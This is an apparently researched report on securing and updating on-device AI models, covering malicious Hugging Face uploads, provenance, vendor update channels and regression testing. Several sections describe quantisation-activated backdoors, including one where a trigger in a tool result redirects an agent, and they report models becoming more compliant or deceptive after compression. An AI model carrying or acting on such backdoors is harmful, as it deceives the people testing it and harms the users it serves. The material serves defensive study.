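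In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that the site's scanner had missed. The models' pickle files were broken, but Python ran the malicious code before reaching the damaged part. CNCF's *nullifAI* says that the code connected to an attacker's computer and that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* says that, judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a real campaign. Hugging Face improved the scanner afterwards.

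Attackers have kept using the format. Rapid7, another security company, found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that consisted of a 10.2 KB pickle file with no real weights. It was downloaded 108 times in three days. Every scanner on the site had either reported "No issue" or not yet finished.

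A correct warning may not be enough to protect users. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described adapter files that collected information from the user's computer and sent it to an outside server. Hugging Face had marked the files as unsafe, but anyone could still download them.

Safer formats store data without instructions for Python. A safetensors file lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. GGUF files add settings and the tokenizer. Formats for phones also describe the model's calculations, but the runtime performs only the operations it supports. These formats remove an attacker's easiest way to run code, but the attacker may still find a bug in the program that reads them, and any format can hold weights that make a model misbehave.

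They also don't help when the malicious code is in another file. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a real OpenAI model and told users to run a script included with it. On Windows the script installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the attackers had almost certainly inflated the figure. HiddenLayer found six related repositories with a similar script, five of which had "GGUF" in their names. The attackers could have signed all these files correctly, and a user would then have noticed the fraud only by checking whether the signature came from OpenAI.

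An operating-system vendor can avoid this danger for its own system model by using a data-only format and shipping no scripts for the user to run. It has much less influence over a computer owner who follows instructions on a web page.

### Bills of materials and provenance

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it can include the datasets, the base model, any adapters and the software used in training. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for such lists, can record which model another one came from. But neither format cryptographically verifies this lineage, as Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A publisher could name the wrong base model, by mistake or on purpose.

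Signed provenance, a statement of which inputs and process produced a particular file, is harder to fake. For ordinary software, a framework called SLSA grades how much a recipient can rely on such statements. Its first build level requires only that the provenance exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires protections that stop the people who start a build from forging it. In March 2026, The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026) announced that SLSA had reached graduated status, OpenSSF's highest stage for a project.

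The equivalent for models is still under development. In November 2025, OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced a paper in which the coalition, an industry group, recommended signing based on Sigstore. The coalition's members then began work on levels for AI that extend SLSA. Models tend to have longer development chains than ordinary software, so one open question is how many steps back a recipient should check.

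With complete records, a company could trace a problem forwards as well. Maruseac gives the example of an outdated dataset. GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that connects supply-chain records, could list every model in use that was trained on it. For a phone maker with one base model and dozens of adapters, the list would show which of them to retrain. GUAC could also produce the bill of materials automatically.

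There is little public evidence of these records for models that ship with devices. OpenSSF names model publishers and repositories as adopters, but doesn't mention Gemini Nano or Apple's system models. Apple and Google may well keep detailed records internally. Apple has published a description of how it trained its 2025 models, but outsiders can't use it to verify which data and training run produced the file on a particular phone.

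### When the signed model is the problem

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only under a certain condition, usually a trigger such as a particular phrase in the input. The publisher's signature on the model is still valid if the publisher planted the backdoor or didn't notice it. Maruseac says that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it.

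Quantisation can itself trigger harmful behaviour hidden in a model. Because rounding gives many different weights the same 4-bit value, two models can behave differently at full precision but become almost identical after quantisation. An attacker can use this to publish a model that passes every test at full precision but becomes harmful when quantised to run on a phone. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with simple rounding methods. Egashira and colleagues extended the attack to the more complex methods that most GGUF users rely on.

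They altered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, in a different way for each of three harmful behaviours. These are the results for a common 4-bit version:

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
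| Answers that mention a planted brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the first altered model seemed safer than the original. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 65.7 to 64.6 after compression, so a user who checked its general ability would have seen nothing unusual. The team also attacked the safety training of models small enough for phones. An altered Llama 3.2 3B complied with none of the harmful test requests at full precision and with 75% of them when compressed to 4 bits.

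Signatures and provenance records wouldn't have revealed this attack, because every statement in the chain is true. The attacker signs the full-precision model, and an honest volunteer quantises it and signs the result. The records would later help someone find the attacker and every copy made from the same weights.

*AGENTQ* (2026) applies the idea to agents and adds a trigger. In one demonstration, a server ran the same 9-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and at 4 bits, and only the 4-bit version carried out the attack. The software rounded the model as it loaded it, so the files on disk were identical for both versions, with the same hashes, and would have had the same signature. In another test, a tool returned text containing the trigger to the agent. The attack succeeded in all 30 attempts at 4 bits and in none of 30 at 16 bits. A stranger who knew the trigger might therefore only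 need to get it into a web page or message that the agent reads.

*AGENTQ* offers no defence, but it recommends running the same model at full precision and at each quantisation setting and comparing the results. This should work well against the models in the table, because their bad behaviour shows up in ordinary requests. It works less well when the bad behaviour depends on a secret trigger. The six models in *AGENTQ* never chose the attacker's tool without the trigger, so a tester who didn't search for triggers could have compared thousands of answers and found no difference.

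Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising can disrupt the attack. Egashira and colleagues restored the original level of code security this way, but the right amount of noise differed tenfold between two models, and the amount that suited a small Qwen model noticeably harmed Llama 3.1 8B. They found suitable amounts by trial and error and had no rule for predicting them. *ReQOR* (2026) uses only harmless inputs to try to repair the changes that quantisation makes inside a model. Its designers had to choose all the settings without seeing whether an attack still succeeded, because a real defender doesn't know which behaviour to look for.

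Compression doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors either. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes one whose trigger appears in the model's own earlier answers, where a filter on the user's messages wouldn't find it. Four existing defences, including quantisation, barely weakened it. The attack still succeeded in nearly every case on versions of Mistral and Gemma.

A company that trains and compresses its own system model has both the original and the compressed version and can compare them before release. An app developer who downloads a ready-made 4-bit file may have nothing to compare it with, unless the file can be traced to a full-precision original that is still available.

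## How an update reaches the device

A company that fixes a fault in a model still has to get the fix onto every device that has the old version. Apple updates its on-device model when the user installs a new release of the operating system. Microsoft sends its small language model, Phi Silica, to PCs as a separate package through Windows Update. AICore downloads Gemini Nano on Android, and Chrome downloads its own copy on computers.

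The table compares these four channels as they stood in 2026. Most of it comes from the companies' own documents, but the evidence of staging in Chrome comes from a user's logs.

| | Apple | Phi Silica | AICore | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an update | The user updates the operating system | Windows Update offers a package | A new model version becomes available | The browser starts and finds a new version |
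| Conditions | A device that supports the new release | The latest cumulative Windows update | A supported phone with Android 14 or later | Unmetered connection, sufficient performance |
| Staging | Apple's notes mention none | Microsoft's notices mention none | Volunteers can test preview models | Google's servers can enable it for some users first |
| Size | Up to 14 GB for all of Apple Intelligence | Not in the notices | Several gigabytes | About 4 GB |
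| Version label | The system version, such as 26.4 | A number such as 1.2608.951.0 | A generation, such as Nano 4 | A number on an internal page |
| What users can refuse | The whole system update | Use of the model, app by app | Google's help page offers no choice | The model and all its updates |
| Return to the old model | Not in Apple's notes | Not in the notices | Possible for up to three days | Not in Google's documentation |

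### Apple's model changes

Apple told developers about a new on-device model in February 2026, for version 26.4 of its operating systems, and about another in June, for version 27. In both cases the model changes when the user updates the operating system, without any action by the app's developer, so the same app can give different answers after the update. Apple asks developers to retest their prompts each time. In February it added that they might have to maintain separate prompts for each model version.

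Apple's notes describe each change in one sentence. The February model was better at following instructions and using tools, and the June model followed instructions more accurately. Apple included no test scores or examples of requests that would now get a different answer.

Users can't install one of these releases and keep the old model, because the new model comes with it. Users who postpone the update keep running the old model, with any faults it has. Turning off Apple Intelligence may not remove the model. Cuevas says in *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model* that disabling it recovers 7 GB, but on macOS 27 the files stay on the disk.

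### AICore and its spare copy

Google can update AICore and its models on Android without waiting for a new version of the operating system. Google Play delivers the AICore software. In June 2026, according to jetstream.blog's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services*, Google moved AICore to a settings page for components that Android needs to work properly. That update was labeled v20260430.00, which identifies the software, not the model weights.

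AICore downloads a new model in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days. Google says that if the new version "encounters an error", the phone can return to the old one immediately instead of downloading gigabytes again. Once the system confirms that the update is stable, it deletes the old copy. 9to5Google (2026) reported this explanation in May, when Google added it to a help page about AICore's storage use.

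Google doesn't say what counts as an error. A phone can easily detect that a model won't load or keeps crashing, but it can't easily detect that the new model misses more scam messages than the old one. The spare copy therefore probably protects more against technical failures than against bad answers. If users take a week to notice bad answers, the old files will already be gone.

Developers can download models before their full release through Google's AICore Developer Preview program and test them with their own prompts. Google warns that these models may be slower and less accurate, and may make the phone less stable. To leave the programme, a developer removes AICore's updates, installs the normal version and downloads the models again.

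### Chrome's background updates

Chrome checks for a new base model whenever the browser starts, and for new adapters every day. It keeps using the current model while it downloads the new one, then switches to the new one without a restart. A prompt running during the switch may fail. Google sends the whole model each time because the weights can differ so much between versions that calculating and applying a patch would be slow.

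The first download needs about 20 GB of free disk space, although the installed model takes up only about 4 GB. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reported this requirement in August, when Google revised its help page. According to Google's 2025 documentation, Chrome skips the initial space check for updates, so a fairly full computer can still receive a repair. If space runs very low, Chrome deletes the model, even while someone is using it. Chrome then downloads it again only when a website or other application requests it.

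Users can find the version number on one of Chrome's internal pages. In August 2025, a user in the discussion *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?* (Leung, 2025) reported having "v3Nano", version 2025.06.30.1229. Websites can't read this number. Thomas Steiner, replying to Ellis (2025) in the same developers' group, wrote that this was deliberate and that users wouldn't know when an update had happened. If a site's summaries suddenly get worse, its developer therefore has no automatic record of which model produced them.

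### Phi Silica's version history

Phi Silica runs on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a dedicated AI chip. Microsoft's *KB5124880*, a notice from August 2026, describes a typical update. Windows Update downloads and installs the package automatically, provided the PC already has the latest cumulative update, which bundles recent Windows fixes. A company that holds back cumulative updates therefore also holds back updates to the model. After installation, the PC's update history lists "2026-08 Phi Silica version 1.2608.951.0 for Intel-powered systems".

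Microsoft makes separate packages for PCs with Qualcomm, Intel and AMD chips, probably because each maker's AI chip needs its own build. In Microsoft's list of AI component releases, Phi Silica had one package in April 2025, version 1.7.824.0, and three in May, all numbered 1.2505.838.0. Since May, the second part of the version number has apparently been the year and month of the build.

The packages also differ by Windows release. These are three of the versions that Microsoft delivered for Windows 11 26H1 in early 2026:

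| Version | Qualcomm | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2511.1196.0 | KB5078973 | None | KB5078972 |
| 1.2601.1273.0 | KB5079265 | KB5079266 | KB5079267 |
| 1.2603.373.0 | KB5089866 | KB5089865 | KB5089864 |

Both Qualcomm packages in the first two rows date from February. The Intel package in the second row replaced no earlier update, according to Microsoft's *KB5079266*, so Intel PCs apparently started one version later. The list omits at least one Qualcomm package, KB5083513, which must have come between the February packages and the April package that replaced it.

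AMD PCs with 26H1 then received versions 1.2604.515.0 and 1.2605.856.0, the second in June. In August they moved to 1.2607.840.0, according to Microsoft's *KB5124892*. Intel PCs with the older 24H2 and 25H2 releases got 1.2608.951.0 the same month. Two fully updated PCs could therefore have different versions, and the one with the older Windows release could have the higher version number.

The notices reveal almost nothing about what changed. Microsoft's *KB5090934* calls the April version for Intel PCs "a new release", and *KB5077534* mentions only "improvements" in a version for Qualcomm PCs. Microsoft doesn't report whether it changed the weights, a filter or the runtime, and it gives no test results. If a researcher found that Phi Silica had started to answer a dangerous question it used to refuse, the update history might show which package arrived just before, but the notice wouldn't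 show whether Microsoft intended the change.

A new version number doesn't prove that the weights are new. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* (2026) reports that four other components, including image search, moved to version 1.2607.840.0 on 28 July. The number seems to identify a shared build of several Windows components. Notebookcheck also counted 62 Phi Silica entries in Microsoft's list by August, but each chip's package has its own entry, so there were far fewer versions of the model.

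It's unclear whether users can remove Phi Silica. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* describes a settings page with the model's publisher, version and size, and a button to uninstall it. Notebookcheck later found that only the image generator was removable, so the button may have existed only in a test version. Users can stop individual apps from using local models, but this doesn't remove the model.

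### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a vendor sends an update to a small share of devices, watches for failures and then sends it to more. This limits the damage if the new version is bad, but devices that get the update later go longer without its fixes. Microsoft introduced the option to remove its image generator gradually in a preview update on 28 July 2026, then released it to all eligible PCs with 24H2 or 25H2 on 11 August.

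A staged release works best when failures are easy to count. A vendor can collect crash reports from the first 1% of devices and halt the release if crashes increase. If the new model's only fault is giving confident wrong answers about medicines, the crash reports will look normal and the release will continue.

Once a bad model has reached most devices, the vendor can roll them back to an earlier version. AICore's spare copy makes this quick, but only for three days. After that, or on a channel that keeps no old copy, the vendor has to send the earlier weights again as a new update, which takes as long as any other update of that size. Rolling back also restores any faults the newer model had fixed, and devices must be able to distinguish the vendor's rollback from an attacker's.

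### The dispute over Chrome's download

On 4 May 2026 Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on his website, That Privacy Guy. He had created a new Chrome profile on 23 April for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. Software loaded each site and waited five minutes, with no keyboard or mouse input. Six days later he found 4 GB of Gemini Nano weights in the profile.

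Hanff reconstructed what had happened from a macOS log of file changes. Chrome created the model's folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April and moved the finished file into place at 16:53:22, 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. TechRadar's *'The climate costs are insane'* reported that the model arrived within 15 minutes of the profile's creation, but by Hanff's account the profile was already a day old.

Hanff attributes the download to a setting that Google switches on remotely for selected users. According to Google's documentation, Chrome also sometimes starts the download when a web page merely checks whether the model is available, if the profile is new and scam detection is active. One of the audited websites may have triggered the download this way instead. In either case, the file arrived without anyone asking for an AI feature.

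News outlets reproduced much of this. Engadget's reporter found the file on a Mac and deleted it, but it returned several minutes later. A second Mac and a colleague's laptop didn't have it at first, which fits a staged release but could also reflect differences in hardware. Android Authority found that on Windows the file came back when the browser restarted. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Google Chrome silently install a 4GB AI model on users’ devices?* summarised a fact check that rated the claim "mostly true", because the download affected only some desktop computers and users could opt out.

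Google replied that the model supported scam detection without sending data to the cloud, and pointed to a setting it had begun to introduce in February for turning the model off. Turning off "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings deletes the model and stops further downloads, whereas deleting the file by hand doesn't stop them. Engadget noted that Hanff had overlooked this setting, but Android Authority found in May that some users still didn't have it.

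Hanff replied on That Privacy Guy that the law required Google to ask first. He also argued that the switch came too late to give users a choice. In his logs, a single rollout setting controlled both the download and the appearance of the switch, so he couldn't have refused the model beforehand. This is strong evidence about his own profile, but it doesn't show how many other users were in the same position.

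His argument about the wording beside the switch was weaker. He showed on That Privacy Guy that Google had removed its promise that the models ran "without sending your data to Google servers". He suggested that the promise might have been false, might soon become false, or might have worried Google's lawyers. But he offered no evidence that the local model sends data to Google, and Google had made nearly the same promise in its reply to the press that week.

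In October, Hanff (2026) added that around 30 of 100 leading English-language sites were using Chrome's AI interface to recognise visitors' devices, to profile the visitors for advertising, or both. The figure comes from his own count. If he is right, Google has a good reason to hide the model's version from websites, because each extra detail makes a device easier to recognise.

### Consent and prompt repairs

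Asking users for permission can delay repairs to a model. If Chrome asked before every update, some people would postpone the answer or close the window, and their computers would keep a model with a known fault. Installing everything automatically avoids this delay, but it takes up disk space with software people may not want.

Chrome could resolve much of the conflict by asking once, before the first download, and then updating the model automatically for those who accept. Hanff similarly wanted Chrome to ask permission or wait until the user first tried an AI feature, and to respect the decision of anyone who deleted the model. A person who refused would have no outdated model to fix. Chrome's off switch already has this effect because it removes the model.

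Scam detection is the hardest case because people benefit most from a warning they didn't know to ask for, so waiting until they request the feature would leave many unprotected. Google could still explain this in the first prompt and let users decide. Hanff argues that EU law already requires such a prompt (see the section on legal duties).

### How many devices remain exposed

A simple model shows how delays and refusals affect safety. Suppose a vendor releases a repair on day 0. A share *p* of devices never installs it, and the rest install it after an average delay of *T* days, with the same chance of updating on each day. The share that still has the fault after *t* days is then:

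*p* + (1 − *p*) × e^(−*t*/*T*)

Suppose *p* = 10% and *T* = 20 days. After 30 days, e^(−30/20) is about 0.22, so about 22% of the devices that will eventually update haven't yet done so. These are about 20% of all devices. Another 10% will never update, so about 30% still have the fault, or about 300,000 devices out of a million.

The next table keeps *p* at 10% and varies the average delay:

| Time since release | *T* = 20 days | *T* = 10 days | *T* = 1 day |
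|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 87% | 77% | 14% |
| 30 days | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| 90 days | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In the first month, shortening the delay makes the most difference. By day 90, nearly all the remaining exposure comes from devices that never update, which a faster channel doesn't help. Staging also prolongs exposure. If every device had to wait an extra week for the repair to become available, the share exposed on day 30 would rise from 30% to about 38%.

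These inputs are invented because Apple, Microsoft and Google don't give the share of devices on each model version in their update notes. Real adoption wouldn't follow the curve exactly, because staged releases start slowly and many people update after a reminder. Any real figures should count only devices that have the model, since a computer isn't exposed once Chrome has deleted it.

### Why filters and prompts can change faster than weights

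The average delay of one day in the table's last column is more realistic for a small file than for a new model. Vendors can often reduce the harm from a faulty model without changing the model itself, by adding a phrase to a block list (the words and phrases a filter rejects), retraining the filter, or rewriting the instructions that accompany each request.

These parts are much smaller. Hanff's logs include a 7 MB control file that specifies which weights Chrome should fetch, and four smaller models that he identified as text-safety and prompt-routing models. At 50 megabits per second, a 7 MB file downloads in about a second, while 4 GB of weights take about 11 minutes. A vendor can also send the small file over connections where it would hesitate to send gigabytes.

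The larger difference is in how much testing each update needs. A new entry in a block list affects only texts that match it, so the vendor can search a collection of ordinary messages to see which ones it would wrongly block. New weights can change any answer in any language, and the vendor has to compress them again, test them on each type of chip and retrain every adapter. A changed instruction falls in between because it affects every request that uses it but leaves the weights and adapters unchanged.

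How fast a small part arrives depends on the channel. Chrome checks daily for adapters and similar files, so someone who leaves the browser open for two weeks can get new ones, while a new base model has to wait for the next start. Apple announced its improved guardrails in February 2026 alongside the new model for version 26.4. If the guardrails came only with that system update, users who postponed it got them no sooner than the new model's weights.

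## Testing a new or compressed version

Before a vendor sends new weights to millions of devices, it has to check whether they are better than the old ones. A model can improve on average and still start failing at things it used to do well, so an average score isn't enough. Compression can cause such failures even when nobody meant to change the model's behaviour.

### Repaired and broken cases

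Suppose a scam detector classifies 95% of test messages correctly and its replacement classifies 96% correctly. The new version repairs 4% of all the messages and breaks 3%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 92% | 3% | 95% |
| Old version wrong | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Total | 96% | 4% | 100% |

Cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are called negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all test cases, which is 3% here. Three out of every four errors the new version makes are therefore new to users.

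The two accuracy figures don't show how many cases the new version broke. Accuracy could also rise from 95% to 96% with no broken cases, or with as many as 4%, since any broken cases are among the 4% that the new version gets wrong.

Negative flips can also be concentrated in one group of users. If a tenth of the test messages are in Hindi and all the negative flips are among them, the new version fails on 30% of the Hindi messages after the old version handled those same messages correctly. The vendor would still see an overall improvement of one percentage point.

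### Apple's MUSCLE study

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study, measured negative flips in open models. The team took four pairs of older and newer versions, trained a LoRA adapter on each version for the same task with the same procedure, and compared the two versions' answers. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The last column gives the rate after the team applied its own method for reducing flips.

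| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | With MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | HellaSwag | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | HellaSwag | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 4.2% |

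The Llama update improved accuracy by only 0.17 points, but it changed about a tenth of the answers from right to wrong and slightly more than a tenth from wrong to right. Such changes were rarer when the new model was much better than the old one. A vendor that releases small, frequent improvements should therefore expect many newly wrong answers for each point of accuracy it gains.

A text has no single correct summary, so the team scored each summary by how many words it shared with one written by a person. After the Llama update, the average score rose slightly, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. That figure overstates the damage because it includes even trivial drops.

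MUSCLE reduces flips by training the new version's adapter further on the same task. When the adapter already predicts a token correctly, training keeps its scores close to the new model's. Otherwise, training pulls them towards the old model's, since the old model may have got that token right. Only training needs both models, so a phone would store just the new base model and one adapter.

MUSCLE cut negative flips by about 40% in the Llama update and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Results for the larger improvements were mixed. In the update from Phi 1.5 to 2, it cut negative flips by 29% on the mathematics test but slightly increased them on HellaSwag. In the update from Phi 1 to 1.5, it barely reduced them in mathematics and lowered the new model's score from 30.0% to 27.0%. The team didn't test updates that change the tokenizer, and warned that the new model could inherit the old one's biases.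 MUSCLE trains for one known task at a time, so it can't protect every prompt that outside developers have written for a general model.

### Looking for flips as they happen

Later researchers have tried to detect a likely flip while the model is answering. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of open models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters. (They calculate the flip rate as a share of the old model's correct answers, which would make the scam detector's rate 3.2% instead of 3%.)

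The new model's confidence was the most useful warning sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing how strongly the two versions favoured the same answer helped more often for harder mathematics and code. No single sign worked best for every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

Sheng and Lu also demonstrated a fallback that sends risky requests to the old model. This would be demanding for a phone, which would have to store two models and sometimes run both. AICore keeps the old model for only three days, and only to recover from errors. If a vendor had replaced the old model because of a safety fault, a fallback would also keep the faulty model in use.

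Returning every user to the old version can also break cases that the new version handled correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, but going back lost 21.8% of the judgements that the newer version got right. One of the study's two prompts also produced much higher rates than the other for nearly every model family, so app developers can reduce their risk of regressions by testing several prompts across versions.

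### Why Apple's developers can't keep an old model

A developer whose app works well with the current model might want to keep the app on that version when newer ones come out, which is called version pinning. In June 2026, an engineer replied to a developer's question about this in Apple's *For Model Control & Metadata* that there was "currently no way to pin an app" to a version of the on-device model. The engineer recommended using Apple's Evaluations framework to find prompts that had got worse.

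Pinning would protect apps from negative flips, but it would also let them keep a model with a known safety fault. If different apps pinned different versions, the phone would have to store several models of many gigabytes each. Apple's policy avoids both problems but leaves developers to find and repair whatever an update breaks. A developer who needs a model that doesn't change can include one in the app but is then responsible for updating it.

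Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* sets out what developers should do for each release:

1. Record the answers that the app's prompts produce with the old model.
2. Run the same prompts on the new model and compare the answers.
3. If a prompt needs changing, keep a separate version of it for each model the app supports.
4. Have the app check the system version and choose the matching prompt.

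The developer has to complete the first step during the beta programme, the only time Apple provides the older model alongside the new one. The records cover only the prompts the developer thought to test.

The fourth step works because the model changes with the operating system. An app can use one prompt on versions 26.0 to 26.3 and another from 26.4 onwards. But the check for 26.4 also succeeds on version 27, so unless the developer adds another branch, the app will send the June model the prompt written for the February 2026 model.

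Developers also have to decide where to keep the prompts. Changing a prompt stored inside the app requires a new release. If the app fetches its prompts from a server, the developer can try a new one on a few users and quickly restore the old one if it does worse. The app can save the latest prompt for use offline. Changing the prompt doesn't restore the old model, so a better prompt may not fix every case that broke under the new one.

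### The guardrail change of February 2026

Apple's version 26.4 release both introduced the new model and loosened the guardrails, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Suppose a children's app asks for a summary of "Little Red Riding Hood" and the old guardrails block the wolf's attack as violence. If the request works after the update, the developer can't easily tell whether the looser guardrails allowed it or the new model described the scene more mildly.

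A looser filter needs testing for both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed requests. Apple wanted to allow harmless requests that the old guardrails had blocked, but the same change could let through harmful ones that they had correctly stopped. These negative flips would matter most to developers who relied on Apple's filter instead of adding their own. Apple's notes contain no figures for either kind of error.

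### Adapters under version 27

An adapter can't simply move to a new base model, because training fits it to one particular set of weights. Echterhoff and colleagues write the weights of a task-adapted model as θ + Δ, where θ is the base model and Δ the adapter. If an update replaces θ, Δ still adds the same numbers, but they were trained to correct the old weights.

In version 26, Apple's software refused mismatched adapters. A developer reported on Apple's forum in August 2025 that the system compared a signature in the adapter with the installed model and returned an error if they differed. According to Apple's documentation, quoted in *Foundation Models Custom Adapters* (Crosley, 2026), each adapter worked with only one model version, and an app without a compatible adapter would hit an error while running.

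Developers had to retrain, test and publish their adapters again for each new model. Each adapter took up about 160 MB, so they had to host the adapters outside the app and let each phone download the one for its model version. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple asked developers to evaluate every adapter for safety as well as quality.

Apple has since stopped supporting adapters as of version 27, according to a reply in its forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* to a developer who asked for a version 27 toolkit in June 2026. The last toolkit, 26.0.0, doesn't work with version 27 or later. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, a staff member suggested the new Core AI framework to developers who needed more customisation.

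It's less clear whether adapters trained before the February update worked equally well after it. Apple had promised a new toolkit for every model update, and version 26.4 brought a new model, but the download page lists only one full toolkit for all of version 26.

Developers who used an adapter to enforce a particular style or policy now have to rely on prompts and tools, or switch to their own model. Switching would let them choose when the model changes, but they might lose Apple's guardrails.

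### How compression can weaken refusals

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, and these small changes can affect whether the model refuses a request. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If a model asked for malware scores "I" (as in "I can't help") only slightly higher than "Sure", rounding the weights can reverse the order. Once the reply starts with "Sure", the model tends to continue complying.

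In *Q-resafe*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of compression on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct, using four methods. AWQ rounds the weights without further training, while AQLM rounds them and then fine-tunes the result. LLM-QAT simulates the rounding during training, and QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter for the quantised model.

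Before compression, Llama 2 complied with 0.3% of the harmful requests in the main test and Gemma with 9.2%. These are the rates for Llama 2 afterwards, using harmless conversations for the methods that need training data:

| Weights | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA | After Q-resafe repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% | 1.6% |
| 4 bits | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 1.8% |
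| 3 bits | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% | 12.4% |

Rounding probably didn't cause all of this damage. QLoRA's rate is almost the same at 8 bits as at 4, although 8-bit weights are far more precise. This suggests that the extra training caused much of the damage, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. The content of that data mattered a great deal. With sets of only ten examples designed to make the model comply, the three methods that use training data produced rates between 71% and 85% for 4-bit Llama 2.

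Q-resafe, the team's repair method, uses the original model as a teacher. It gives both versions the same prompt, marks the original's answer as preferred and the compressed model's as rejected, and trains the compressed model towards the preferred answer. It estimates which weights matter most by multiplying each one by its effect on the model's error, and changes only those. Updating the top 60% took 1.2 hours of GPU time and lowered the rate to 1.8%, while updating only the top 20% left it at 13.9%.

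Ordinary preference training on all the weights achieved almost the same safety as Q-resafe. A model compressed with LLM-QAT complied with 1.5% of harmful requests after 9.6 GPU hours of preference training, compared with 1.6% after 1.2 GPU hours of Q-resafe. Q-resafe is therefore mainly a way to restore refusals with less compute. It was least successful at 2 bits, where the repaired model still complied with one harmful request in eight.

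### What later studies found

No published study from 2026 appears to repeat the Q-resafe experiment directly, but several asked related questions and reached different answers.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether compressed models that still do well on ordinary tasks also keep their refusals. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and format it compared, refusals fell by at least 10 points while the main quality score stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. In a tenth, quality fell slightly more. In the worst case, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8, so a vendor that checked only quality might have approved it.

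This hidden loss of refusals appeared in seven of the 11 versions compressed with AWQ or a similar method, GPTQ, but in none of the six in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format. One of those six still failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

Other tests found smaller losses of safety after compression. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma 7B Instruct gave safe answers to about 93% of harmful English prompts both before and after 4-bit compression. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ. The AWQ drop is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

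Safety behaviours other than refusal can also change. In one model tested in *Jagged Robustness* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the rate of deceptive answers by 11 points and compliance with unsafe requests by about 4 points. Another compression method, AWQ, also increased deception but made the model comply with fewer unsafe requests, so a test of refusals alone would have made AWQ look like an improvement.

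Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, helps to explain the disagreement. The study covers three models of a size that fits on phones, and Kaya registered the main tests before collecting the data. Simple 4-bit rounding moved two of the models in opposite directions:

- Qwen2.5 3B became easier to push into a harmful reply. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, as judged by another language model. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase, of 19 points, with a wide margin of error.
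- Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The share fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. But the model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

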